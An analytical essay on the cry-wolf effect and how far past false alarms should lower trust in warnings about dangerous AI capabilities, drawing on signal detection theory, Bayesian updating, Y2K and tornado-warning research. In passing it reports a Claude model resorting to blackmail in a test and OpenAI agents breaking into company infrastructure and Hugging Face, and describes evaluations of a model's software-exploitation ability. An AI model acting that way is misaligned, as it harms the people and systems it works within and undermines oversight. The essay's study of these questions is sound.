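# How the credibility of past warnings shapes responses to evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

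## Warnings, false alarms and evidence of dangerous AI abilities

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to a warning because they believe earlier warnings were false. The name comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who tricks his neighbours by shouting "wolf" so often that nobody comes to help when a wolf does appear. The effect now matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers and outside scientists often warn that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, before anyone has been harmed. How governments and the public respond depends partly on the warner's credibility, meaning how much a warning from that source changes listeners' beliefs or actions.

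Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) said that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company did not plan a general release. A columnist replied in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, then released it, and nothing bad had followed. Gary Marcus made the same comparison in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, after Anthropic had put Mythos on sale with added safeguards. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also compares the two models but reaches the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic had backed its warning with concrete findings.

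Everyone in this dispute can agree that GPT-2 did little harm. The critics go further and treat the earlier warning about it as a reason to doubt a different company's warning seven years later. How good a reason this is depends on why GPT-2 did little harm and how strong the new evidence is.

### The four outcomes

A danger is either there or not, and a person who might warn of it either speaks or stays silent. That gives four outcomes.

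| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Warner speaks | True warning | False alarm |
| Warner stays silent | Missed threat | Justified silence |

A threat also counts as missed if somebody did warn of it and nobody acted, since the harm is the same.

Psychologists call this scheme signal detection theory and use it to score people's judgements. In an example from Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, a person looks at 50 old items and 50 new ones and has to say which are which. The person recognises 40 of the old items, a hit rate of 80%, and wrongly calls 5 of the new ones old, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The other two rates follow from these, with 20% of the old items missed and 90% of the new ones correctly rejected.

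Evidence of danger comes in degrees and is noisy, so some harmless cases look alarming and some dangerous ones look mild. Two overlapping bell curves can represent this on a scale of how alarming the evidence looks, with the curve for dangerous cases further to the right than the one for harmless cases. A person deciding when to warn sets a threshold on this scale and speaks up when the evidence exceeds it. A teaching graph from Hanover College shows the hit rate as the share of the danger curve beyond the threshold, and the false-alarm rate as the share of the harmless curve beyond it. Because the same threshold applies to both curves, lowering it to catch more dangers also produces more false alarms.

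An exercise from Claremont Graduate University puts the peaks of the curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the curves have the standard bell shape and equal width, three positions of the threshold give these results:

| Threshold | Dangers warned of | Dangers missed | Harmless cases that set off a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (at the peak of the danger curve) | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| Middle (halfway between the peaks) | 82% | 18% | 18% |
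| Lenient (at the peak of the harmless curve) | 96% | 4% | 50% |

If only 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, a warner at the middle threshold will correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 17 of the 90 harmless ones. Two warnings in three are then false, even though the warner is honest and has fairly good evidence. At the lenient threshold, false alarms rise to 45. Only better evidence, which moves the curves apart, can reduce both kinds of error together. With the peaks 3 standard deviations apart, a halfway threshold misses 7% of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 7% of harmless ones.

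In the memory test, the experimenter knows which items are old, and the person's answers can't change that. A real warning, however, can change whether the predicted harm occurs. If people act on the warning and prevent the harm, an observer who looks only at the outcome will wrongly count the warning as a false alarm.

### Four things people call crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, the boy who cried wolf was lying. People now also apply his name to at least three other cases. In an honest false alarm, the warner believed in a danger that did not exist. In an exaggerated warning, the danger was real but smaller, less likely or further off than the warner said. In an averted threat, the danger was real but did no harm because people acted in time.

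Lies, honest false alarms, exaggerations and averted threats ought to affect a warner's credibility very differently, although they can look alike because little visible harm follows the warning. A lie is a reason to doubt whatever else the liar says. An honest false alarm may be a sign of a poor instrument or a threshold set too low, but anyone who warns of rare dangers will raise some. After an exaggeration, a listener has reason to discount the next claim, but not to ignore it. An averted threat should, if anything, raise the warner's credibility.

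Critics usually accuse AI companies of exaggerating dangers for profit. The Straits Times columnist, for example, calls fear the ultimate sales pitch. The critics may well be right about the motive, but a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from an inflated one, so the motive does not show whether a given model is dangerous.

### Y2K, an averted threat and an exaggerated one

The Y2K repairs are the standard example of an averted threat, and they show how hard it is to prove that a threat was averted. Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s, engineers, auditors and governments warned that computers everywhere might fail together on 1 January 2000. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the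 Year 2000 Technology Problem. The day brought mostly minor glitches, and people increasingly felt that the problem had been a myth or a scam.

The Y2K problem was real. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) lists faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility moved its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same at an assembly plant, and the security system would let nobody in or out. Engineers missed other faults. From January 2000 a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas is not a disinterested witness, because he had led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, but the reactor's shutdown during a test is a matter of fact rather than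 his opinion.

The serious objection to the Y2K repair effort is that it was too large. The economist John Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and many small businesses and schools made no repairs, yet none of them suffered much. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any significant failure. Quiggin would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they broke.

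Defenders of the repairs reply that latecomers used tools and corrected software that the early starters had paid for. Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the original claim that somebody had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, and he asks why Australia did not wait and borrow too. A partial answer is that somebody had to go first. Italy is also not quite the example of inaction that the comparison needs. According to figures that Thomas reproduces, Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States, though the Americans had started earlier, so the gap over the whole decade was probably wider.

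Some of the best evidence of exaggeration comes from the Senate committee, even though it judged the spending justified. Forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests indicated a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline-seekers inflated the threat, and says some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. The threat was real and was partly averted, but the warnings exaggerated it and some suppliers were dishonest. A smaller programme would probably have prevented most of the serious failures.

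Quiggin also describes an incentive that exists well beyond computing. An official who called for full repairs ran little risk, because a quiet New Year could always be taken as proof that the repairs had worked. An official who advised waiting would have been blamed for any failure. A claim to have averted a disaster therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that none occurred. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) was assessing its own work when it announced that hard work had averted significant disruption, though the Swedish reactor test supports its claim.

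### Kinds of evidence about what AI can do

The closest AI equivalent to setting the clock forward is a capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous or help a person do it. Not every warning is based on one, and some evaluations provide much stronger evidence than others.

Expert opinion is the weakest support for a warning, though it may be all there is when a danger is new. An expert can describe a route to harm that nobody has tested yet. But experts disagree, and some have a stake in how serious a danger appears. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology says a large fraction of cybersecurity professors thought Anthropic's model was about what they had expected. He adds that security vendors and corporate security chiefs have a rational incentive to point to the worst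 case.

Question-and-answer tests produce a score that anyone with access to the model can check. If the testers tried hard to get good answers, a low score is fair evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help. A high score is weaker evidence that it can help, because growing a virus takes more than knowing how it behaves. Scores can also miss a change in what a model can do. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same on a set of graduate-level science questions, at 94.6% and 91.3%. On a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and the newer one 181 times. The science questions were not designed to measure hacking, so a reader who saw only those scores would not have known about this change.

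Trials with human participants come closer to measuring what a person could do with the model's help, which is the real worry. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the AI system and the other its usual tools, normally the internet, and set both the same task. The difference in performance is called the uplift, meaning how much better a person does with the AI system than with other tools. If 30% of the internet group and 45% of the AI group finish the task, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison group is essential because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift.

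Such trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and small trials provide little evidence either way. With 20 people in each group, those same percentages would be consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 45. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a trial of that size could easily miss a real threat. Researchers also have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and volunteers with a few hours may do worse, or better, than a determined group with a year.

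Developers use results like these to decide when a model has reached a safeguard threshold, a capability level set in advance at which they must apply stronger protections. Applying these protections is easy to confuse with issuing a warning. A developer may apply them because its tests show the dangerous ability, or only because its tests can no longer rule it out. In the second case, a later finding that the model was harmless would not show that anyone had raised a false alarm.

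All of this evidence is more convincing when it comes from someone other than the developer. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, passes on a cybersecurity specialist's complaint that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and the human role in the tests were unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, did have early access. Scientific American reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. This largely answers the suspicion that the claims were marketing. But outside evaluators can also use unrealistic tests, and the institute acknowledged that the model had faced almost no defences.

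Real incidents are the strongest evidence that a danger exists, because there is no test whose realism can be disputed. But they come later than other evidence, sometimes after the damage is done, and they are a poor measure of uplift, because an attacker who used AI might have succeeded without it. A lack of incidents is even harder to interpret, since the model may be harmless, the safeguards may be working, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Milder signs sometimes appear before a serious incident. According to the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, quoted in The Decoder, the AI-written security reports he received were obviously wrong and rather funny until the situation changed abruptly in early 2026.

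To judge whether an old warning should count against a new one, a reader needs to know exactly what the warner predicted, what became of that danger, what evidence came later, who checked it, and who acted on it. The remark "They said that about GPT-2" addresses only what became of one danger. It doesn't explain why the harm didn't occur, and it provides no evidence about Claude Mythos.

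## How far a failed warning should lower trust

If someone accurately warns each night of a one-in-ten chance of a wolf, no wolf should come on about nine nights out of ten. Nine quiet nights are therefore little reason to trust the warner less. The neighbours may still have a reason to stay in bed, if running up the hill so often is more trouble than the sheep are worth. Whether to respond is a separate question from whether to believe the warner, and it is easier to settle.

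### When a warning is worth acting on

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put prices on Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 give up $60. Three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs the village p × $600 on average, while running to help costs $60 whether or not there is a wolf. Helping is therefore the cheaper choice whenever p is above 60/600, or 10%. With C for the cost of responding and L for the loss that a response would prevent, people should respond when

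p > C / L

The rule assumes that responding works. If the villagers can save only half the sheep, L halves and the threshold doubles to 20%.

A village that follows this rule will put up with far more false alarms than Aesop's villagers, who gave up after two or three. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, writes on her blog, world spirit sock puppet, that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a call, up to 99 false alarms are worth bearing to stop one attack. The village breaks even at 99, because answering 100 calls is as bad as losing the flock, and it comes out ahead with fewer.

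The shepherd's neighbours may have had a better reason than impatience for ignoring him. Suppose he thinks the flock is worth 100 times the effort of a response, and they think it is worth only 10 times. His warnings are right once in 21 times, or 4.8%. He should call out because that is well above his threshold of 1%, but they should stay at home because it is below their threshold of 10%. Answering 21 calls would take them 21 units of effort and save them only 10. The neighbours can believe everything he says and still ignore him, even on the night the wolf comes. An observer would probably call this a cry-wolf effect, though the shepherd's credibility has not fallen. Making the response easier would help more than improving his reputation. If one neighbour could go and look, and fetch the others in time, the effort of answering a call would fall to about a sixth and the same warning would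 be worth heeding.

People who issue warnings may do so less often if they expect the public to tire of false alarms. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that fewer people comply as more warnings prove false. In the simplest version of their model, where forecasts of every probability are equally common and precautions are very cheap compared with the loss, the best policy is to warn only when the probability exceeds 58%. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. With such a threshold, the public is not warned of a 40% chance of a storm, even when a precaution would be well worth taking. Roulston and Smith concede that the relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. In their model, the higher threshold saves less than 5% when events are rare and the public is very intolerant of error.

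They would prefer forecasters to publish the probability and let each listener decide how high it must be before acting. The shepherd and his neighbours could then agree on the chance of a wolf and still disagree about what to do. An experiment by University of Washington researchers, described by PreventionWeb, offers some support for this. False alarms reduced compliance with weather warnings, and warnings worked best when they included a probability.

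The rule also minimises only the average cost, but people often care more about avoiding ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The average cost was lowest when 8% of harmless days set off a warning, but the losses in an unusually bad month were lowest at 23%. Someone who fears a catastrophe should therefore accept more false alarms than someone who wants to minimise the average cost. Rarer hazards leave less room for false alarms, however. Stephenson's formula implies that the warning system in this example saves money on average only if its hit rate is more than 3.2 times its false-alarm rate. If the hazard struck on one day in 3,000, the hit rate would have to be over 300 times the false-alarm rate, which few instruments achieve.

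Writing about AI, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. Price grants that it is reasonable to worry that a warner could then justify almost any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. He replies that listeners must rely on the warner's expertise, and that the probabilities AI scientists give are far from tiny. That reply is fair, but it means that the cost-loss rule depends on trust, because when both the probability and the size of the loss come from the warner, a listener has to decide how reliable those estimates are.

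### What a quiet outcome shows

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives how much trust a listener should lose after a failed warning. The listener starts with the odds of one view against another and multiplies them by how many times as likely the outcome was under the first view as under the second.

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander works through the fear that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine new arms. A listener starts out thinking it equally likely that each new weapon carries a 2% risk and that there is no risk at all. Three deliveries then pass without a nuclear attack. That outcome was certain if there was no risk, and had a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94%, if the risk was 2%. The odds of the 2% view therefore move from 1:1 to 0.94:1, so the listener should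 still give it a probability of 48.5%.

A warner who had put the risk at 90% would fare far worse, because the chance of three quiet events would then have been one in a thousand. The same calculation for other cases shows how strongly the result depends on the number the warner gave:

| Quiet events so far | Belief in a warner who said 2% | Who said 20% | Who said 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
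| 1 | 49.5% | 44% | 9% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 45% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 50 | 27% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Belief in the 2% warner would fall to 10% only after 109 quiet events. Alexander assumes even starting odds, and a listener who started with little trust in the warner would still have little at the end. Three quiet events are weak evidence, so they barely support either the warner's critics or the warner.

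*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) illustrates the same arithmetic with a story. A boy warns twice of a 5% chance of a wolf, and no wolf appears either time. The villagers treat his estimate as a failed prediction, ignore his third warning and get eaten. If his estimates were accurate, there was a 90% chance that no wolf would appear after either of the first two warnings, and even after 13 it would be slightly more likely than not that none had come. Woods blames the villagers for failing to think in probabilities. That blame is fair only because the boy stated a probability in advance. Someone who shouts "wolf" and later explains that he meant a 5% chance does not deserve the same leniency.

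### Risks that rise, and risks that do not

Alexander's main argument concerns dangers that grow. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine, then ignores similar warnings about 250 mg and 500 mg and is fine again. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that nobody knew where the dangerous dose began, and each safe dose was evidence only about doses up to that size.

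A safe dose can make the next one more worrying. Suppose the doctor is sure that the drug becomes lethal at one of ten equally spaced doses, and thinks each is equally likely. The risk of the first dose is one in ten. If the patient survives, nine possibilities remain, so the risk of the next dose is one in nine. After eight safe doses, the risk is one in two.

Alexander thinks warnings about larger AI models work the same way. Critics complained that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ computing operations and then 10²⁴, had been wrong both times, and were now worrying about 10²⁵. He replies that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, so it is worth checking for these abilities at each step. His premise has proved right for hacking. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's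 infrastructure and then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Clark co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but his account draws on what OpenAI staff disclosed at a security conference.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten pressed Alexander on when a person should stop believing in a danger that keeps failing to arrive. One reader gave the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, this person should still be 98% sure, but after 990 days the odds should be about even. Confidence should barely change for most of the wait and then fall sharply near the end, so someone who remains confident halfway through may be reasoning correctly. The calculation works because the deadline is fixed in advance. Alexander uses the example of Fidel Castro's death, where an actuarial table serves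 the same purpose as a deadline. It would be unusual for Castro to reach 110, but if he reached 150 we would need another theory. AI has no such table, and another reader noted that it is not even obvious whether to measure the approach of danger in years, computing power or training data.

Some readers objected that the argument assumes its conclusion, since critics of AI warnings deny that the danger is bound to arrive. The objection is partly right. The drug analogy is strong for abilities that testers have watched improve from one model to the next, such as finding flaws in software. It is weaker for a claim such as "a sufficiently capable AI will turn on its makers", because people disagree about whether that risk rises with capability.

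Alexander sets his own limit with a character named Penny Panic, who warns before every American election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. When they win and no dictatorship follows, she repeats the warning. The risk of dictatorship doesn't rise steadily with each election, so her listeners should keep the estimate they had before she spoke and lower their trust in her according to the odds she gave. They should lose trust slowly if she said 2%, but stop relying on her after three elections if she said 90%. A person who repeats a warning should therefore explain why the risk is higher this time.

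### Checking in place of trust

Most public warnings come without a probability. The warner either raises the alarm or stays silent, so listeners have to guess how easily that warner is alarmed. A hypothetical case shows how much the guess matters. Suppose 2% of new AI models are dangerous in some particular way. A reliable warner raises the alarm over 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, while an alarmist raises it over every model.

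Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. A reliable warner flags 18 of the dangerous ones and 98 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous. If listeners think the warner is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist who flags every model, the expected counts become 19 dangerous models and 539 safe ones, and the chance falls to 3.4%.

Suppose an outside body now tests the model and gets an alarming result that is 20 times more likely if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. This result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 20.

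| What listeners think of the warner | Chance of danger after the warning | After the warning and the alarming test |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly reliable | 15.5% | 79% |
| Equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist | 3.4% | 41% |
| Certainly an alarmist | 2% | 29% |

Even with no trust in the warner, a positive test raises the chance of danger to 29%, nearly double the chance after a fully trusted warning alone. A government that would act at 10% should ignore the alarm from a warner it doubts and act once the test comes back positive.

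Using the same numbers, suppose listeners think a warner is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist, then hear a warning and later learn for certain that the model was safe. A reliable warner would have raised that alarm 10% of the time and an alarmist always, so the probability that the warner is reliable drops from 50% to 9%. A warning from the same source about the next model would raise the chance of danger only from 2% to 2.2%. This source loses much more trust than the 2% warner in Alexander's example, and the larger loss is justified because a careful warner seldom raises an unqualified alarm about a safe model. But the false alarm gives listeners no reason to discount tests, so an alarming test of the next model would still bring the chance of danger to 31%.

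A correct warning restores little trust, since an alarmist would have given it too. Reporting that a model is safe restores far more. The alarmist in this example never does that, so even one such report would prove that the warner is reliable. Real alarmists are less consistent, but a developer that has often reported finding nothing dangerous is still more credible when it does report a danger.

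These results assume that listeners know the error rates, agree on the 2% starting point, trust the testers, and can tell a false alarm from an averted threat. Most importantly, they assume that the test does not share the warner's mistakes. If the outside body only reanalyses data that the warner selected, its result should multiply the odds by much less than 20. If a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 4% of safe ones, a reassuring result would cut the probability of danger after the trusted warner's alarm from 15.5% to about 3.7%.

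### Why warners stay silent or exaggerate

In practice, people who give warnings know that listeners are judging them, and they adjust what they say. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years, and that a $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm. The researchers told half that their names would be public and half that they would stay anonymous. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Another study, with 539 Americans, compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing one million. Expected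 deaths were about the same, but fear of blame averaged 4.39 for the unlikely storm and 3.65 for the likely one. Among 500 AI researchers who considered AI risks of equal importance, worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for an unlikely but severe risk and 2.96 for a likely, milder one.

These differences are modest, mostly well under a point, and they come from imagined situations in which nobody's career was at stake. But the fear is partly justified. Caviola and colleagues also found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a decision to warn was less justified when the danger did not appear, even though the warner had the same information in both cases. Participants judged warners less harshly if the warners had said beforehand that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing.

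An honest warner may also stay silent to avoid looking biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants. The listener cannot be sure of this, because some advisers always push for more action whatever they know. If an honest adviser reports real evidence for action, she sounds like one of the biased ones, and the listener will give her advice less weight next time. If she cares enough about her reputation, she stops passing on what she knows and the listener learns nothing. An AI company that found a real danger in its own model might play it down for the same reason, if it expected critics to treat the announcement as marketing.

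Other audiences reward exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that people in public discussions often judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened. Someone who constantly predicts calamity then looks prescient whenever one arrives, and nobody counts the false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, so that every warning given at 90% probability counts, including those not followed by a disaster.

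Even a warner with a good record may be deceiving the listener. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. That person gains credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Someone with hostile motives has the same reason to be accurate, until they can gain more from one large deception than from keeping their reputation. A listener should therefore ask what the warner stands to gain this time, and demand more evidence when the gain is unusually large.

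Competition between AI companies makes this harder. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. In the model, a lab that tries to overcome this by disclosing only its most alarming evidence undermines its rival's trust in shared evidence.

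For example, if a lab runs 20 tests on a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A rival who sees one alarming result, without knowing how many other results the lab withheld, learns very little from it. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

Checking cannot replace every kind of trust, though. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia about two firms that both know their race may end in disaster. Each is unsure whether the other would stop, and when trust is low, both race on until the disaster comes. Better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Early stopping becomes stable again only when monitoring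 is fast enough. An outside test could settle whether a model is dangerous, but each lab could still be unsure what the other would do about it. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how real labs behave.

### Warnings that cannot fail

All the calculations so far need an outcome that could count against the warner. "AI will eventually cause a catastrophe" has no date and no probability, so a year without one cannot refute it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The critics argue that nobody can show the theory to be false if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares point to earlier systems, including a Claude model that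 resorted to blackmail in a test, as signs that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is a thoroughly human behaviour. The critics have a stake in the dispute, since they run an AI company and say their opponents accuse it of helping to destroy the world.

The complaint is a good reason to withhold credit, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. If a theory fits every possible observation equally well, then by Bayes' rule no observation can raise or lower its probability. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the decisive test comes only once an AI is powerful enough to win, and a danger of that kind could be real even if no fair test were possible beforehand.

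Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, explains why so many surviving worries are hard to investigate. Suppose people give each new worry a 10% chance of being justified. When they can investigate a worry properly, they will end up less worried in about nine cases out of ten. Worries that nobody can investigate stay at 10%. After some years, a disproportionate number of the remaining worries will be hard to investigate, whether or not they were ever the most serious.

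Grace accepts that someone who warns only of small probabilities can always say afterwards that the disaster was never likely, and could go on raising alarms forever. She proposes collecting detailed records of what a person or movement has predicted and scoring them properly, instead of denouncing every warning whose danger fails to appear. She also says people ask her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She knows of nobody who did, but regrets her habit of rushing to say so, because the denial concedes that even one such warning would have been shameful.

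Scoring would expose Penny Panic quickly, but it works much more slowly on people who warn of rare catastrophes. If a warner says 5% each time, about 60 warnings would have to pass without a catastrophe before a judge could put the odds at 12 to 1 that the true risk was 1% rather than 5%. Hardly anyone issues 60 comparable warnings in a career, so most of the record will have to come from smaller claims that can be checked soon, such as what the next model will be able to do in a test.

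## Tornado warnings, where the effect of false alarms has been measured

The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director, Graham (2026). Each warning covers a specific area and expires at a set time. It is usually clear within about an hour whether a tornado came, and the agency surveys damage afterwards to confirm reports. Few other dangers produce so many warnings with known outcomes, so tornado warnings provide the best chance to measure whether false alarms make people stop responding.

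The standard measure is the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

The false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be false, is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate described earlier, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning. In the example of 100 AI models, the warner at the middle threshold had a false-alarm rate of 18% but a false-alarm ratio of about two-thirds.

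The false alarm ratio for US tornado warnings is about 70%. The National Weather Service's current target is 71% or less, and the agency met its target in nine of the twelve years from 2011, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). In 2005 the ratio was 77%, according to the agency's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget*. A warning counts as false even if a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or just after the warning expires.

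### Casualties and reported behaviour

Some parts of the country get many more false alarms than others. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used those differences to look for a cry-wolf effect in casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and how much notice people had. Where the local share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between one place and the average), tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more.

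That would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is indirect, because casualty records do not show who took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for other reasons. The Southeast, for example, has many brief, weak tornadoes, which are hard to warn of accurately, and many mobile homes, which give poor protection. Unless the analysis fully adjusts for such differences, it will attribute to false alarms some deaths that they did not cause.

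Trainor, Nagele and colleagues measured behaviour more directly in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). They telephoned 804 people soon after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have acted. If half the people in one county act on a warning, the estimate implies that about 45% would act in a similar county with a ratio ten percentage points higher. The same difference went with about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

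Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and women, white people and the over-65s were over-represented. Most respondents also thought false alarms were rare. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. The ratings did not vary with the county's actual false-alarm ratio once other factors were held constant. If false alarms work by making people distrust warnings, people who notice more of them should be less likely to act, but the ratings did not predict who took action.

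A larger survey, reported in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that neither the true false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. The survey covered 4,162 adults in twelve south-eastern states. Respondents put their local ratio at 39% on average, when the true average was 87 to 88%, and their estimates did not correlate with the true ratios.

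The figures Lim and colleagues report give a 95% confidence interval in which the odds of acting fall by at most about 6% for each ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues' best estimate was an 18% fall, so the difference between the studies isn't simply a case of a weak study missing a real effect.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm in the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older. The county ratios are also noisy, which tends to hide a real effect. The average county in the south-eastern survey had fewer than 13 warnings in five years, so chance alone would typically move the ratio by about ten points.

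The public and the Weather Service define false alarms differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of people described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and some of them said the forecasters had lied. The difference between these definitions is much like the difference between an honest false alarm and a lie. A family that hears a warning, sees a black sky and loses its fence to the wind may well think the forecasters did a good job, even if the Weather Service records a false alarm. That would help explain why people guess a false alarm rate of 39% when the official rate is 87%. The Weather Service also has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, or why.

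False alarms may do more to discourage people from responding when there is no visible danger. In the town of Carnation, where an evacuation siren has repeatedly sounded for no reason, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to see whether an alarm was real. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that nobody else has come. This is only one town, but the behaviour is much closer to Aesop's fable than anything in the tornado surveys.

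Surveys of perceived false alarms are also hard to interpret because distrust may itself make people remember more false alarms. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked perceived false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. But Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the true ratio was. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the distrust or the perception of many false alarms came first.

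People's intentions also do not show what they will do. In the south-eastern survey, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44% said it would make them more critical. Respondents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted on a warning. Lim and colleagues could not explain this result, but perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

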